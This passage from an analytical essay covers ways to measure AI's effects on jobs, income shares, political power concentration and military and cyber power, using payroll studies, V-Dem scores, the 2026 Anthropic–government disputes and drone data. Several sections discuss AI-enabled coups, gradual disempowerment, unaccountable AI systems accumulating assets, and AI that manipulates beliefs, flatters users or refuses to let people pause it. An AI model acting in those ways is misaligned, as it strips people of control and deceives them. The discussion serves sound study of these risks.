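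None of these percentages measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts an email with AI or AI runs the whole accounts department. Of the AI-using firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Adoption could reach 100% with very little change in who does the work. Hours of use or the number of tasks handed over to AI would be better indicators, but few agencies collect them.

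### What the employment studies compare

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths with workers of the same age in the rest.

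Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the comparison group. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the comparison group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from weaker hiring rather than dismissals. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%.

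The 19% gap is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the comparison group, and some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If each group starts with 1,000 young workers and 50 choose a less exposed occupation over an exposed one, the groups end up with 950 and 1,050 members, a gap of 9.5% even though nobody is out of work.

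Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for differences in education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap was 15% on the same measure a year earlier and kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so high rates are a poor explanation. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists. This evidence suggests an effect on young workers but does not reliably show its size.

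SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Critics accept that these workers face a difficult job market but doubt that AI is the cause. A similar fall in youth hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI would suggest a wider slowdown, though that could hide a modest effect of AI. In the ADP data, youth employment in the less exposed jobs grew.

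Bonney and colleagues compare firms instead of occupations. Employment decreases are more common among firms that use AI in more business functions and make larger operational investments in it. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks has no significant link to employment decreases once the analysis controls for those two factors. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those that use it more may differ from the others in ways that also affect employment.

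The dispute is mainly about whether AI caused the young workers' gap. The payroll records show no broad loss of jobs, and a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues is consistent with that. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

Comparisons between occupations also miss any effect that all occupations share, and this weakness will get worse as AI improves. If AI reduced employment by 5% in every occupation, the comparison would show no effect. The method works while there are some jobs AI cannot do, but an AI system that could do any job would leave no comparison group. Analysts would then have to rely on totals, such as the share of adults in work, and on how income is divided.

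### When output triples and the labour share halves

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, so the share can fall a long way while workers as a group become richer. The table shows a hypothetical economy whose output triples while its labour share falls from 60% to 30%. To show who gains, the example also assumes the richest tenth of people own 70% of capital and earn 30% of wages throughout.

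| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | Triples |
| Total wages | 60 | 90 | Rises by half |
| Income from capital | 40 | 210 | Rises more than fivefold |
| Income of the richest tenth | 46 | 174 | Nearly quadruples |
| Income of everyone else | 54 | 126 | Rises 2.3-fold |

If output tripled while the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, total wages would still rise by half. They would fall only if the labour share dropped below 20%, a third of its starting level. At 3% annual growth, output would take about 37 years to triple, and total wages would rise by 1.1% a year over that period. Someone looking only at wages would see no sign of a transformation, even though owners of capital would have gone from receiving two-thirds as much as workers to more than twice as much.

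Total wages also don't show how many people earn them. If half the workforce in this example lost their jobs, each remaining worker would earn three times as much as before. An analyst therefore also needs the employment rate and the median wage.

The labour share is hard to measure. A café owner's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her equipment, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. Engineers who receive company shares may be partly workers and partly owners. A change in how statisticians treat these cases could move the labour share by a few percentage points, so small movements are weak evidence of a real change.

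A stable labour share is also weak evidence that people still do most of the work. If the tasks that still need people are weak links, meaning that they limit total output, spending shifts towards them as machines make everything else cheap. Machines could then do 90% of all tasks while workers kept or increased their share of income. The labour share is therefore more useful for confirming that people have lost their place in production than for warning of it early.

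### Why full automation could raise or lower wages

If machines could do every job, nobody would pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that did the same work equally well. Workers care about what their pay will buy, and that would not necessarily collapse as machines got cheaper, because the machines would make most goods cheaper too.

A simple model shows both forces. Let output be

Y = A × N^0.7 × R^0.3

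where N is the number of workers, human and machine, R is the supply of things that cannot grow quickly, such as land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market each worker earns 0.7 × Y/N. Suppose machines multiply the total number of workers by 100 while the number of people and the supply of land stay the same. Output rises 25-fold, but output per worker falls by three-quarters because each has far less land to work with, and wages fall with it. If technology becomes four times as productive in the meantime, wages return to where they started, and if it becomes ten times as productive, they rise to 2.5 times their old level.

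In all of these cases the human labour share falls from 70% to 0.7%, because people are now one worker in a hundred. Wages can rise even as human labour becomes almost irrelevant to production. The real outcome would also depend on how long some essential tasks needed people, since pay for those tasks could rise steeply until machines could do them. Some customers might always prefer a human teacher or musician. The direction of wages would therefore not show whether full automation was far away or had already arrived.

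### Owners of capital and the countries they live in

The effect of a lower labour share on inequality depends on who owns the capital. In the example above, everyone outside the richest tenth becomes much better off, but their share of total income falls from 54% to 42%. If everyone owned an equal amount of capital, perhaps through a public fund, the same fall in the labour share would make incomes more equal. Analysts should therefore track capital ownership alongside the labour share.

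The usual measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has all of it. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal recommend tracking it within countries, between countries and for the whole world. In the example, the coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.48, ignoring differences within each of the two groups. Income figures can miss much of the change, because when shares in an AI company rise tenfold, its founders have no income from the gain until they sell. Wealth therefore has to be measured separately. Share prices also fluctuate, and a boom may reverse before it changes who controls anything.

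Incomes could also diverge between countries. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, examines whether AI might widen the income gap between countries, as happened when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. Over the past 25 years that gap has mostly narrowed, because many developing countries grew faster than rich ones. The council points to a large difference in private AI investment, which between 2013 and 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union.

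But investment is an input, and buyers of a technology can gain as much as its producers. The ratio of income per head between countries measures divergence directly. If income per head grew by 5% a year in a leading country and 2% in a follower, this ratio would double in about 24 years. National income is a better basis for the ratio than GDP, because GDP counts output where firms produce it. A country with many foreign-owned data centres might have a high GDP while most of the profits went abroad. Changes also need to be compared with earlier trends. The EU's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, mostly before modern AI existed, so a continuation of that decline would not be evidence of an effect from AI.

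### Where a threshold could lie

Half of all work, weighted by wages, is a natural threshold for transformation, and it appears in Karnofsky's definition. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a higher threshold, AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, which is at least 64% of all tasks if jobs are of equal size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the set of human tasks keeps changing, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. A threshold based on a fixed list of tasks therefore also needs a time limit, because ordinary progress would eventually pass it.

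Changes in wages alter AI's measured share of work even when the tasks stay the same. Suppose office work and care work each account for 50 of every 100 units of wages, and AI then does 80% of the office work. At the original wages, AI does 40% of all work. If competition from AI halves office wages while care wages rise by half, office work now accounts for 25 units and care work for 75, so AI's share drops to 20%. The more AI lowers wages for the work it does, the smaller its share looks at current wages. An analyst could report both figures, but the threshold should use the original wages, for the same reason that it needs a fixed list of tasks.

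The measure also has to specify whether AI could do the work or actually does it. The score of 41.3% on freelance projects covers only a selected kind of remote project. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP, which is roughly 55% of wages if the labour share is 60%. Even if AI could do 41.3% of all cognitive work by value, that would be about 23% of all work, measured by wages. The share it actually does is probably far lower, because most users spend few hours with it.

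## Measuring the concentration of political power

Political power is the ability to settle a question even when others object. AI could concentrate it in three ways that need different measures. A ruler or small group could come to need less consent from others to govern a country. Some governments or AI companies could gain the power to overrule others. And people in general could lose influence to AI systems, whoever owns them.

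These changes can go in opposite directions. If a government took over its country's AI companies, the companies would lose power and the head of government would gain it, while people's combined influence over AI might stay the same. An index that added all three could show no change.

### How experts score democracy

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is the natural starting point for measuring power within a state. This project at the University of Gothenburg publishes yearly democracy scores for 182 countries. It relies on the judgment of country experts because nobody can directly observe whether, for example, courts restrain a president. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turns these judgments into scores.

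1. V-Dem looks for at least five experts to answer each question about a country. They choose among described levels. For one question on election violence, the levels run from 0 (widespread, with many deaths or refugees) to 4 (none).
2. Experts apply different standards, so one person's "somewhat" may be another's "not really". A statistical model uses patterns of agreement to estimate each expert's standards and reliability, and adjusts for them. It can compare experts on different countries because some of them rate several countries and many rate the same descriptions of imaginary ones.
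3. V-Dem combines the results into components that run from 0 to 1.
4. A formula then combines five components into the Electoral Democracy Index. They are elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression and information (X).

index = ½ × (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The first half treats every component as essential, since the right to vote means little if officials falsify the count. In the second half, strength in one component can partly make up for weakness in another. A country that scores 0.9 on all five has an index of about 0.75. If its score for clean elections drops to 0.3, the product in the first half falls from 0.59 to 0.20 and the index falls to 0.47. Countries that score above 0.5 tend to count as electoral democracies in a minimal sense.

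### When institutions keep their form

V-Dem bases its indices mainly on how institutions work in practice, which allows for rulers who ignore a constitution without changing it. Alongside its electoral index, it has a liberal democracy index that also covers individual rights, the limits courts place on the executive, and the limits legislatures place on it. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on the electoral index and on each of those three elements, and then its courts lose most of their force and their score drops to 0.3. The liberal index falls from 0.82 to 0.68, but the electoral index does not change, so an analyst who followed only the electoral index would miss the decline.

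Some ways that democratic institutions could lose power would not show up in either index. For example, members of a parliament might win fair elections and vote freely, but on laws that AI systems draft, explain to them and then administer. If the members could no longer judge what they were voting on, elections would have less effect on how the country is governed. But nobody would have rigged a vote, censored a newspaper or defied a court, so the experts who answer V-Dem's questions might have no reason to lower any score.

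V-Dem also leaves out power held by corporations and power at the global level. Coppedge and colleagues say that they do not measure democracy in either setting. A company that could dictate terms to a government would affect the scores only through its effects on that country's institutions. The scores also arrive late, with the March 2026 release covering events up to the end of 2025.

### How many people a ruler needs

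One measure of how widely power is spread is the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. This number can change while every formal institution stays the same. Even a ruler who is not constrained by courts or elections needs people to carry out orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that dictators today depend on soldiers for military force and on civil servants for government action. If enough of them refuse an order, it fails.

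AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would lower this number. Suppose a state employs 100,000 soldiers and officials who each do one unit of work, and an order succeeds if at least 60,000 units get done. The table shows what happens as machines that always obey take over a growing share of the work.

| Share of work done by machines | People still employed | People who must cooperate | Share of employees who must cooperate |
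|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| 30% | 70,000 | 30,000 | 43% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 60% | 40,000 | 0 | 0% |

At 50% automation, 40,001 people could still stop the order by refusing. At 60%, only 40,000 people are left, and the order would go ahead even if all of them refused. People lose the ability to stop the order while many of them still have jobs, so employment figures would be falsely reassuring.

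The example leaves out the people who run and repair the machines. If 200 technicians could switch them off, the ruler needs most of those technicians. The example also treats all work as interchangeable. If one essential task still needs people, those who do it can block the whole order, however few they are, so the weak links that slow economic growth could also protect political freedom.

No agency publishes this number, and a headcount would only approximate it, because 200 technicians whom a ruler chose for their loyalty are a weaker check than 200 who got their jobs through open competition. A realistic estimate would list the main functions of a state, such as policing, tax collection and running elections, and record who could stop each one by refusing to cooperate and whether machines could replace them. Tax also matters because governments that live on taxes from workers have a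 motive to keep those workers productive and reasonably content, and a fall in labour's share of income would weaken that motive.

### The effective number of actors

Governments and AI companies have no common constitution that experts could score, so analysts often begin with resources. If a few actors hold most of the computing power, they can train and run the strongest systems. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in a market, squares each actor's share and adds up the results:

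H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The inverse of the index, 1/H, is the effective number of actors, or how many equal-sized actors would give the same concentration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the index among their indicators for transformative AI, as a sign that industries are restructuring.

With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, H is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of actors is 3.3. If the two largest actors merge, the shares become 70%, 20% and 10%, H rises to 0.54, and the effective number falls to 1.9. The merger reduces the actual number of actors by 25% but the effective number by 44%, because the merged actor has a 70% share.

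Published shares of computing power are incomplete, but missing detail about small shares hardly affects the index, because it squares each share. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its catalogue and China about 15%. The effective number of countries would be 1.68 if one other country had the remaining 10%, and 1.71 if it were split into tiny shares among many countries. A bigger problem is that the catalogue covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and secret clusters could change the large shares too.

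The result also depends on what counts as an actor. The American share belongs to several competing companies, so counting by company would give a higher number of actors than counting by country. A company may also rent its chips from a rival that could cut it off, which would make the two less independent than they appear.

Shares are also a poor guide to who wins a disagreement. If two shareholders hold 51% and 49% of a company, the effective number of shareholders is 2.0, but the larger one wins every vote decided by simple majority. A government may own no AI chips and still be able to order their owners to switch them off.

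### What happened when Washington and Anthropic disagreed

Two disputes in 2026 tested that ability. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to get approval before foreign nationals could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order apparently applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Just Security. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to screen users by nationality. About two weeks later the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and both models were fully restored on 1 July.

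A measure of the government's power based on its published rules would have been too low. An executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June directive amounted to mandatory licensing. Lawfare describes the directive as the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic complied, although legal scholars doubt that export controls cover the use of a model that stays on its owner's computers.

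In the other dispute, which began over a contract, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered the removal of its products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

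| Question in dispute | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Could the government restrict who used Anthropic's models? | Yes, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone until the government relented |
| Could the Pentagon make Anthropic drop its limits on military use? | No, Anthropic kept them and lost the Pentagon as a customer |
| Could the Pentagon label Anthropic a risk under the narrower law? | No, a California court set the label aside on 27 August |
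| Could it do so under the broader law? | Yes, an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September |

The last answer may change. Morse (2026) thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The government could stop Anthropic from supplying a model but failed to make it supply one on the government's terms. A government that can forbid but not compel still depends on a company's willingness to build and maintain what it wants, although it may be able to turn to a competitor. The government's victory in the appeals court was also limited, because Anthropic remained free to sell to the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out.

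Using a power can also weaken it. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington seemed able to disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). If those customers switched to other suppliers, the same order would affect fewer people next time.

### Why unused power is hard to see

On 11 June 2026, no record of past conflicts would have shown that the Commerce Department could take a leading AI model offline around the world. The department had this latent power but had never used it. Such a power is revealed only in a conflict, when the two sides want different outcomes and one has to give way. While they agree, a company that obeys the government behaves the same as one that could defy it.

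Counting who wins open disputes can understate the stronger side's power, because the weaker side often gives way before a dispute begins. Suppose a government and its AI companies disagree on 100 questions, and the government would win 80 of them if it insisted. The companies foresee 75 of those defeats and quietly adjust their plans. Only the other 25 disagreements become public, and the government wins 5 of them. An observer would conclude that the government wins 20% of the time, when it would actually win 80% of all the disagreements.

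An absence of open conflict can mean that the parties agree or that one of them dominates completely. Evidence from before a conflict helps a little in telling these apart. Investigators can ask who holds the passwords and legal authority to shut a system down, and whether anyone has rehearsed doing so. They can also look for plans that companies dropped after a warning from officials. But a rehearsal in which everyone cooperates can't show what people would do if they objected, and companies that dropped plans under pressure have good reason not to disclose it.

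### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Power could also pass to AI systems without open conflict. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeated them. AI that filled these roles better and more cheaply would remove that dependence.

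Competition would then cause most of the damage. A firm that kept people in charge of decisions would fall behind one that didn't, and a ministry would face similar pressure from rival states. Losses of economic and political influence would reinforce each other, because people with less economic weight would have less say over laws, and governments that depended less on people would do less to protect their economic position. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. The result could be an efficient state that no longer responded to its citizens, who would have no practical way to regain control.

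In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but he doesn't see why the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would. If AI systems do what their owners want and own nothing themselves, all income goes to people who own capital, even after wages have disappeared. Those people would still decide what to buy and therefore what AI produced. Truthful AI advisers would warn leaders who were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that solving the technical problem of aligning AI and still having everyone lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

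If Davidson is right, analysts should look for the change mainly in measures of how concentrated power is among people. But this depends largely on what "aligned" means. An AI system might follow its owner's instructions faithfully while competition pushes the owner to give instructions that benefit nobody in the long run. Davidson himself describes such a world, in which people come to prefer AI products that flatter them and play down the danger, and those who insist on the truth lose influence.

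Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. A well-aligned system might carry out people's wishes better than selfish or incompetent officials do. This is a serious problem for measurement, because the share of decisions made by AI would rise whether people were losing control or getting more of what they wanted.

He adds that a gradual change leaves time to respond. How much time depends on the growth rates. Suppose AI systems that answer to nobody control 1% of the world's assets, and these assets grow by 30% a year while all others grow by 5%. Their share would stay below 10% for 11 years and pass half about 10 years later. A watchful society might well act in the first 11 years, but people who waited for the share to become alarming would have roughly a decade before it passed half.

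Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened organise, strike and vote, and their fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. The history of technology provides plenty of evidence for his view. But resistance works only while those who resist still have something to withhold, and the number of people a ruler needs is a partial measure of whether they do. Jedlička's criticism suggests that power is less likely to become concentrated without a conflict, but it does not show that people would win that conflict.

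### Attempts to measure human influence

Researchers have begun to measure people's influence, but so far mostly in simple models or in the lives of individuals. In computer science, empowerment is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) contrasts it with measures that only check which outcomes remain possible. Suppose someone chooses among four buttons with equal probability, and each produces a different outcome. Their choice carries 2 bits of information about the outcome. If a machine ignores the buttons and picks the outcome itself, all four outcomes can still happen, but the person's choice carries 0 bits. If the machine instead replaces the person's choice with a random one half the time, the choice carries about 0.45 bits, less than a quarter of the original amount.

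This captures the difference between getting a good result and causing it. But bits do not measure importance, since a choice among four lunches carries more information than a yes-or-no referendum. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines a measure of power across many people and uses it as a goal for AI systems. It lists worrying side effects, such as that a system might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it. It leaves people's influence over other people, which is most of politics, for later study.

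*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes scoring society as a whole from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence). Disempowerment counts as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The second condition usefully distinguishes a bad government from an irreversible loss, but the paper gives no procedure for assigning a score. The scale also doesn't show how influence is divided, so a society controlled by one person could in principle get the same score as a well-run democracy.

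The largest body of data concerns private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases together seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings could explain this. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so satisfaction surveys would not detect the problem.

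A rate of one in a thousand is weak evidence about political power, because Sharma and colleagues chose to measure whether people understood their situation and acted on their own values within it, and even a prisoner can do both. Citizens could have healthy conversations with AI while losing all influence over their government.

Public institutions could test more directly whether officials still exercise judgment over an AI system's recommendations. If officials approve 99% of them, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could secretly add 100 recommendations with serious errors and count how many the officials catch. If they caught only 5 rather than 90, their approval would be a formality. The auditor would also have to check that rejected recommendations stayed rejected.

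### Where to set the thresholds

Several thresholds follow from these measures.

| Change | Possible threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentrates within a state | The Electoral Democracy Index falls below 0.5 | Ordinary coups and rigged elections also cause this |
| Power concentrates within a state | Machines could keep the main state functions running if all staff refused | Nobody can be sure until staff refuse |
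| Power moves between governments and AI companies | The effective number of actors falls below 2 | It depends on who counts as an actor |
| Power moves between governments and AI companies | One side can overrule the other, and no independent body can reverse the result | Unused powers stay hidden |
| Influence moves from people to AI | People can no longer reverse most major decisions that AI systems make | Someone has to decide which decisions are major |

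The numerical thresholds are the easiest to check, but they need a baseline. By Epoch AI's figures, the effective number of countries in AI computing was already below 2 in 2025, so being below the threshold in the third row would not indicate a new change at the country level. Many countries have never reached 0.5 on the democracy index. In those countries, a fall in the number of people the ruler needs would be better evidence of change, since it could turn a weak dictatorship into one that officials could no longer restrain.

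The thresholds based on reversal are closer to what people mean by losing power, and analysts can make them fairly precise. They might name 20 decisions in advance, such as who may use the strongest models or when the police may act on an AI system's advice, and require that a body independent of the decision-maker be able to reverse at least 15 of them within 30 days. Independence is essential because decision-makers can also reverse their own decisions. The June order against Anthropic ended in under three weeks, but the government that issued it chose to end it, so this does not show that anyone else could have forced a reversal.

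## Measuring change in military power

No court can reliably enforce a ruling against a powerful state, so disputes between states depend partly on what each could do to the other by force. AI could change military power in several ways. One country might become able to defeat rivals that used to match it, which would change the balance between states. Armed forces everywhere might adopt a new way of fighting, even if none of them gained on the others. Or a nuclear-armed country might stop believing that it could retaliate after an attack, which would end a stable deterrent.

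These changes can occur separately. If two equal rivals replace their infantry with equally good machines, they will fight very differently, but the balance between them will stay the same. If one of them secretly learns to track the other's missile submarines, deterrence will weaken even though neither side's forces have changed. No single measure would detect both changes.

### What the records of 1945 would have shown

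Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of extreme change in one domain. On the night of 9 March 1945, roughly 280 American bombers dropped incendiaries on Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. On 6 August, one aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima that killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year.

| Measure | Reading in 1945 | Would it have revealed the change? |
|---|---|---|
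| Deaths in the worst air raid | About the same for Tokyo and Hiroshima | No |
| Bombers needed to destroy a city | From roughly 280 to one | Yes |
| Explosive force of the largest bomb | From under 10 tonnes of TNT to about 15,000 | Yes |
| US military spending | The bomb project cost about $2 billion, under 1% of spending on the war | No |
| Soldiers, steel and population | Little visible effect | No |
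| How great powers treated one another | Only one country had the bomb until 1949 | Not yet |

The successful measures describe what it takes to achieve a given military result. Totals of resources or deaths fail because the atomic bomb accounted for a small share of both in a war that had already killed tens of millions. Morris's war-making score would not have shown when the change happened, because it compares 1900 with 2000. Before the first test in July 1945, every measure in the table would have failed because the bomb was secret.

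Even the successful measures would have missed what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard as the lasting effect, a change in how great powers weigh the consequences of fighting each other. Mutual deterrence could not begin until a second country had the bomb. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, observe that nuclear fission had few military applications, but that these interacted with strategy in unpredictable ways. An analyst in 1945 could therefore have measured the weapon accurately without knowing how it would affect international politics.

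Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that drone swarms could alter conflict as irreversibly as nuclear weapons did, perhaps without further advances in AI. This change could be measured by the people, money or time that an armed force needs to destroy a given target, much as the effect of nuclear weapons can be measured by the number of bombers needed to destroy a city.

### Soldiers, steel and GDP

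Most indices of military power count resources instead. The best known is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. According to Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the data cover 1816 to 2022 and have six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each component, the index takes a country's share of the world total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

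CINC = (spending + personnel + energy + steel + urban population + total population) / 6

A country with 20% of the world's military spending and soldiers, 10% of its energy and steel, and 5% of its urban and total population scores about 11.7%, the average of the six shares.

A single data error can distort a country's score. Version 3.01 of the data corrected a typing error that had given Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. The correction cut Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. Correlates of War also warns that each component has quirks that limit comparisons over time.

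None of the six components measures AI, and the index could move in the wrong direction if AI replaced soldiers. Suppose a country has 20% of the world total for every component, so it scores 20%. It then replaces half its soldiers with machines that fight equally well. Its share of the world's soldiers drops to 11.1%, and its score drops to 18.5%, although it is as strong as before. The score would fall by the same amount even if the machines made the country twice as strong. New data centres would increase its energy share, but the index gives a kilowatt-hour spent on military AI the same weight as one spent on smelting aluminium.

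Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross totals such as population and GDP are misleading, and that analysts should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A populous country may have a huge output but need most of it to feed, police and look after its people. Since nobody publishes a full account of these costs, a common shortcut is to multiply GDP by GDP per head. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $10,000, and another has 100 million who each produce $60,000. The first has the larger GDP, $10 trillion against $6 trillion, but the second scores 3.6 times as high on the combined measure of power.

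The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies this formula to GDP forecasts, but gives it a weight of only 0.83% in the institute's power index. The formula is equivalent to GDP squared divided by population, so AI affects the score only by changing output or population. A country that used its best AI only to aim missiles would not raise its score. The score would rise by 21% if output grew by 10% and population stayed the same. It would also rise by 25% if machines kept output constant while the population shrank by a fifth.

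Resource indices were unreliable long before modern AI. Tellis (2000), in a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that some classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. The Soviet Union then collapsed from within, and Iraq's forces proved ineffectual in war. The indices are still useful for estimating how long a country could sustain a war, but not how well it would fight.

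### Losses, territory and cost per target

War itself supplies more direct evidence. Analysts can compare the losses each side inflicts with those it suffers, track who holds which territory, and calculate the cost of destroying a target:

cost per target = price of one weapon / chance that it destroys the target

The same approach gives a rough measure of the balance between attack and defence, namely how much a defender must spend to cancel one dollar of attacking force. Suppose an attack drone costs $30,000, and an interceptor costs $100,000 and works 80% of the time. Stopping one drone then costs $125,000 on average, or more than $4 for every $1 the attacker spends. Firing may still be worthwhile to protect a $10 million radar, but the defender will struggle if the attacker can keep sending drones after the interceptors run out.

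Analysts learn little from the ratio of the two sides' losses if both adopt the same technology. Each side might lose one vehicle for every vehicle it destroys, both before and after machines take over the fighting. To detect a new way of fighting, analysts need to know what caused the losses.

The war in Ukraine shows how far these measures can diverge. The military analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, and that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. At $500 each, Ukraine would have spent $1,250 to $2,500 for every drone that arrived, and more for every armoured vehicle destroyed, since many hits do not destroy one. That is still very little compared with the millions a tank is worth. Yet Russia gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory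 in 2024. The figures are good evidence that drones changed how the war is fought, but not that they changed the balance between the two countries, unless drones caused the near-stalemate by making it too dangerous to gather troops for an attack.

This evidence has serious limits. Both armies have reasons to exaggerate, and drone hits are more likely to be recorded than artillery hits because drones carry cameras. Shell shortages also pushed Ukraine to use drones where it would otherwise have used artillery. Most importantly, human pilots steered most of the drones, so the share of losses caused by drones doesn't measure the effect of AI. Both sides have been adding software that guides a drone over the last stretch to its target when jamming cuts off the pilot. Comparing the hit rates of drones with and without this software on the same part of the front would be a much better indicator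 of what AI contributes.

### What cyberattack figures can show

Cyberattacks provide more frequent evidence than wars do, because states and criminals carry them out in peacetime. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning issued on 24 November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that was originally built to test an organisation's defences and that directs teams of AI agents, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent, but that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

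A change can transform military power without adding a new capability. The Hiroshima bomb also did something that hundreds of bombers could already do. The important measure is how much the resources needed for a successful attack have fallen, and the warning as Martin reports it includes no figure for that.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 host machines. This count measures how widely the software has spread, but it doesn't measure damage, and some of the machines may belong to legitimate testers.

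Official counts of serious incidents are also hard to interpret. Security on Screen's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives a figure of 80 for the following year, which would be a fall of 61%. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it was still dealing with about four such incidents a week. That rate implies about 130 between September and April alone, which is hard to reconcile with 80 for the full year unless the agency changed its definition. Neither the earlier rise nor the later fall is therefore safe evidence of a trend. The annual count also ended in August, just before the increase that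 the NCSC described in November.

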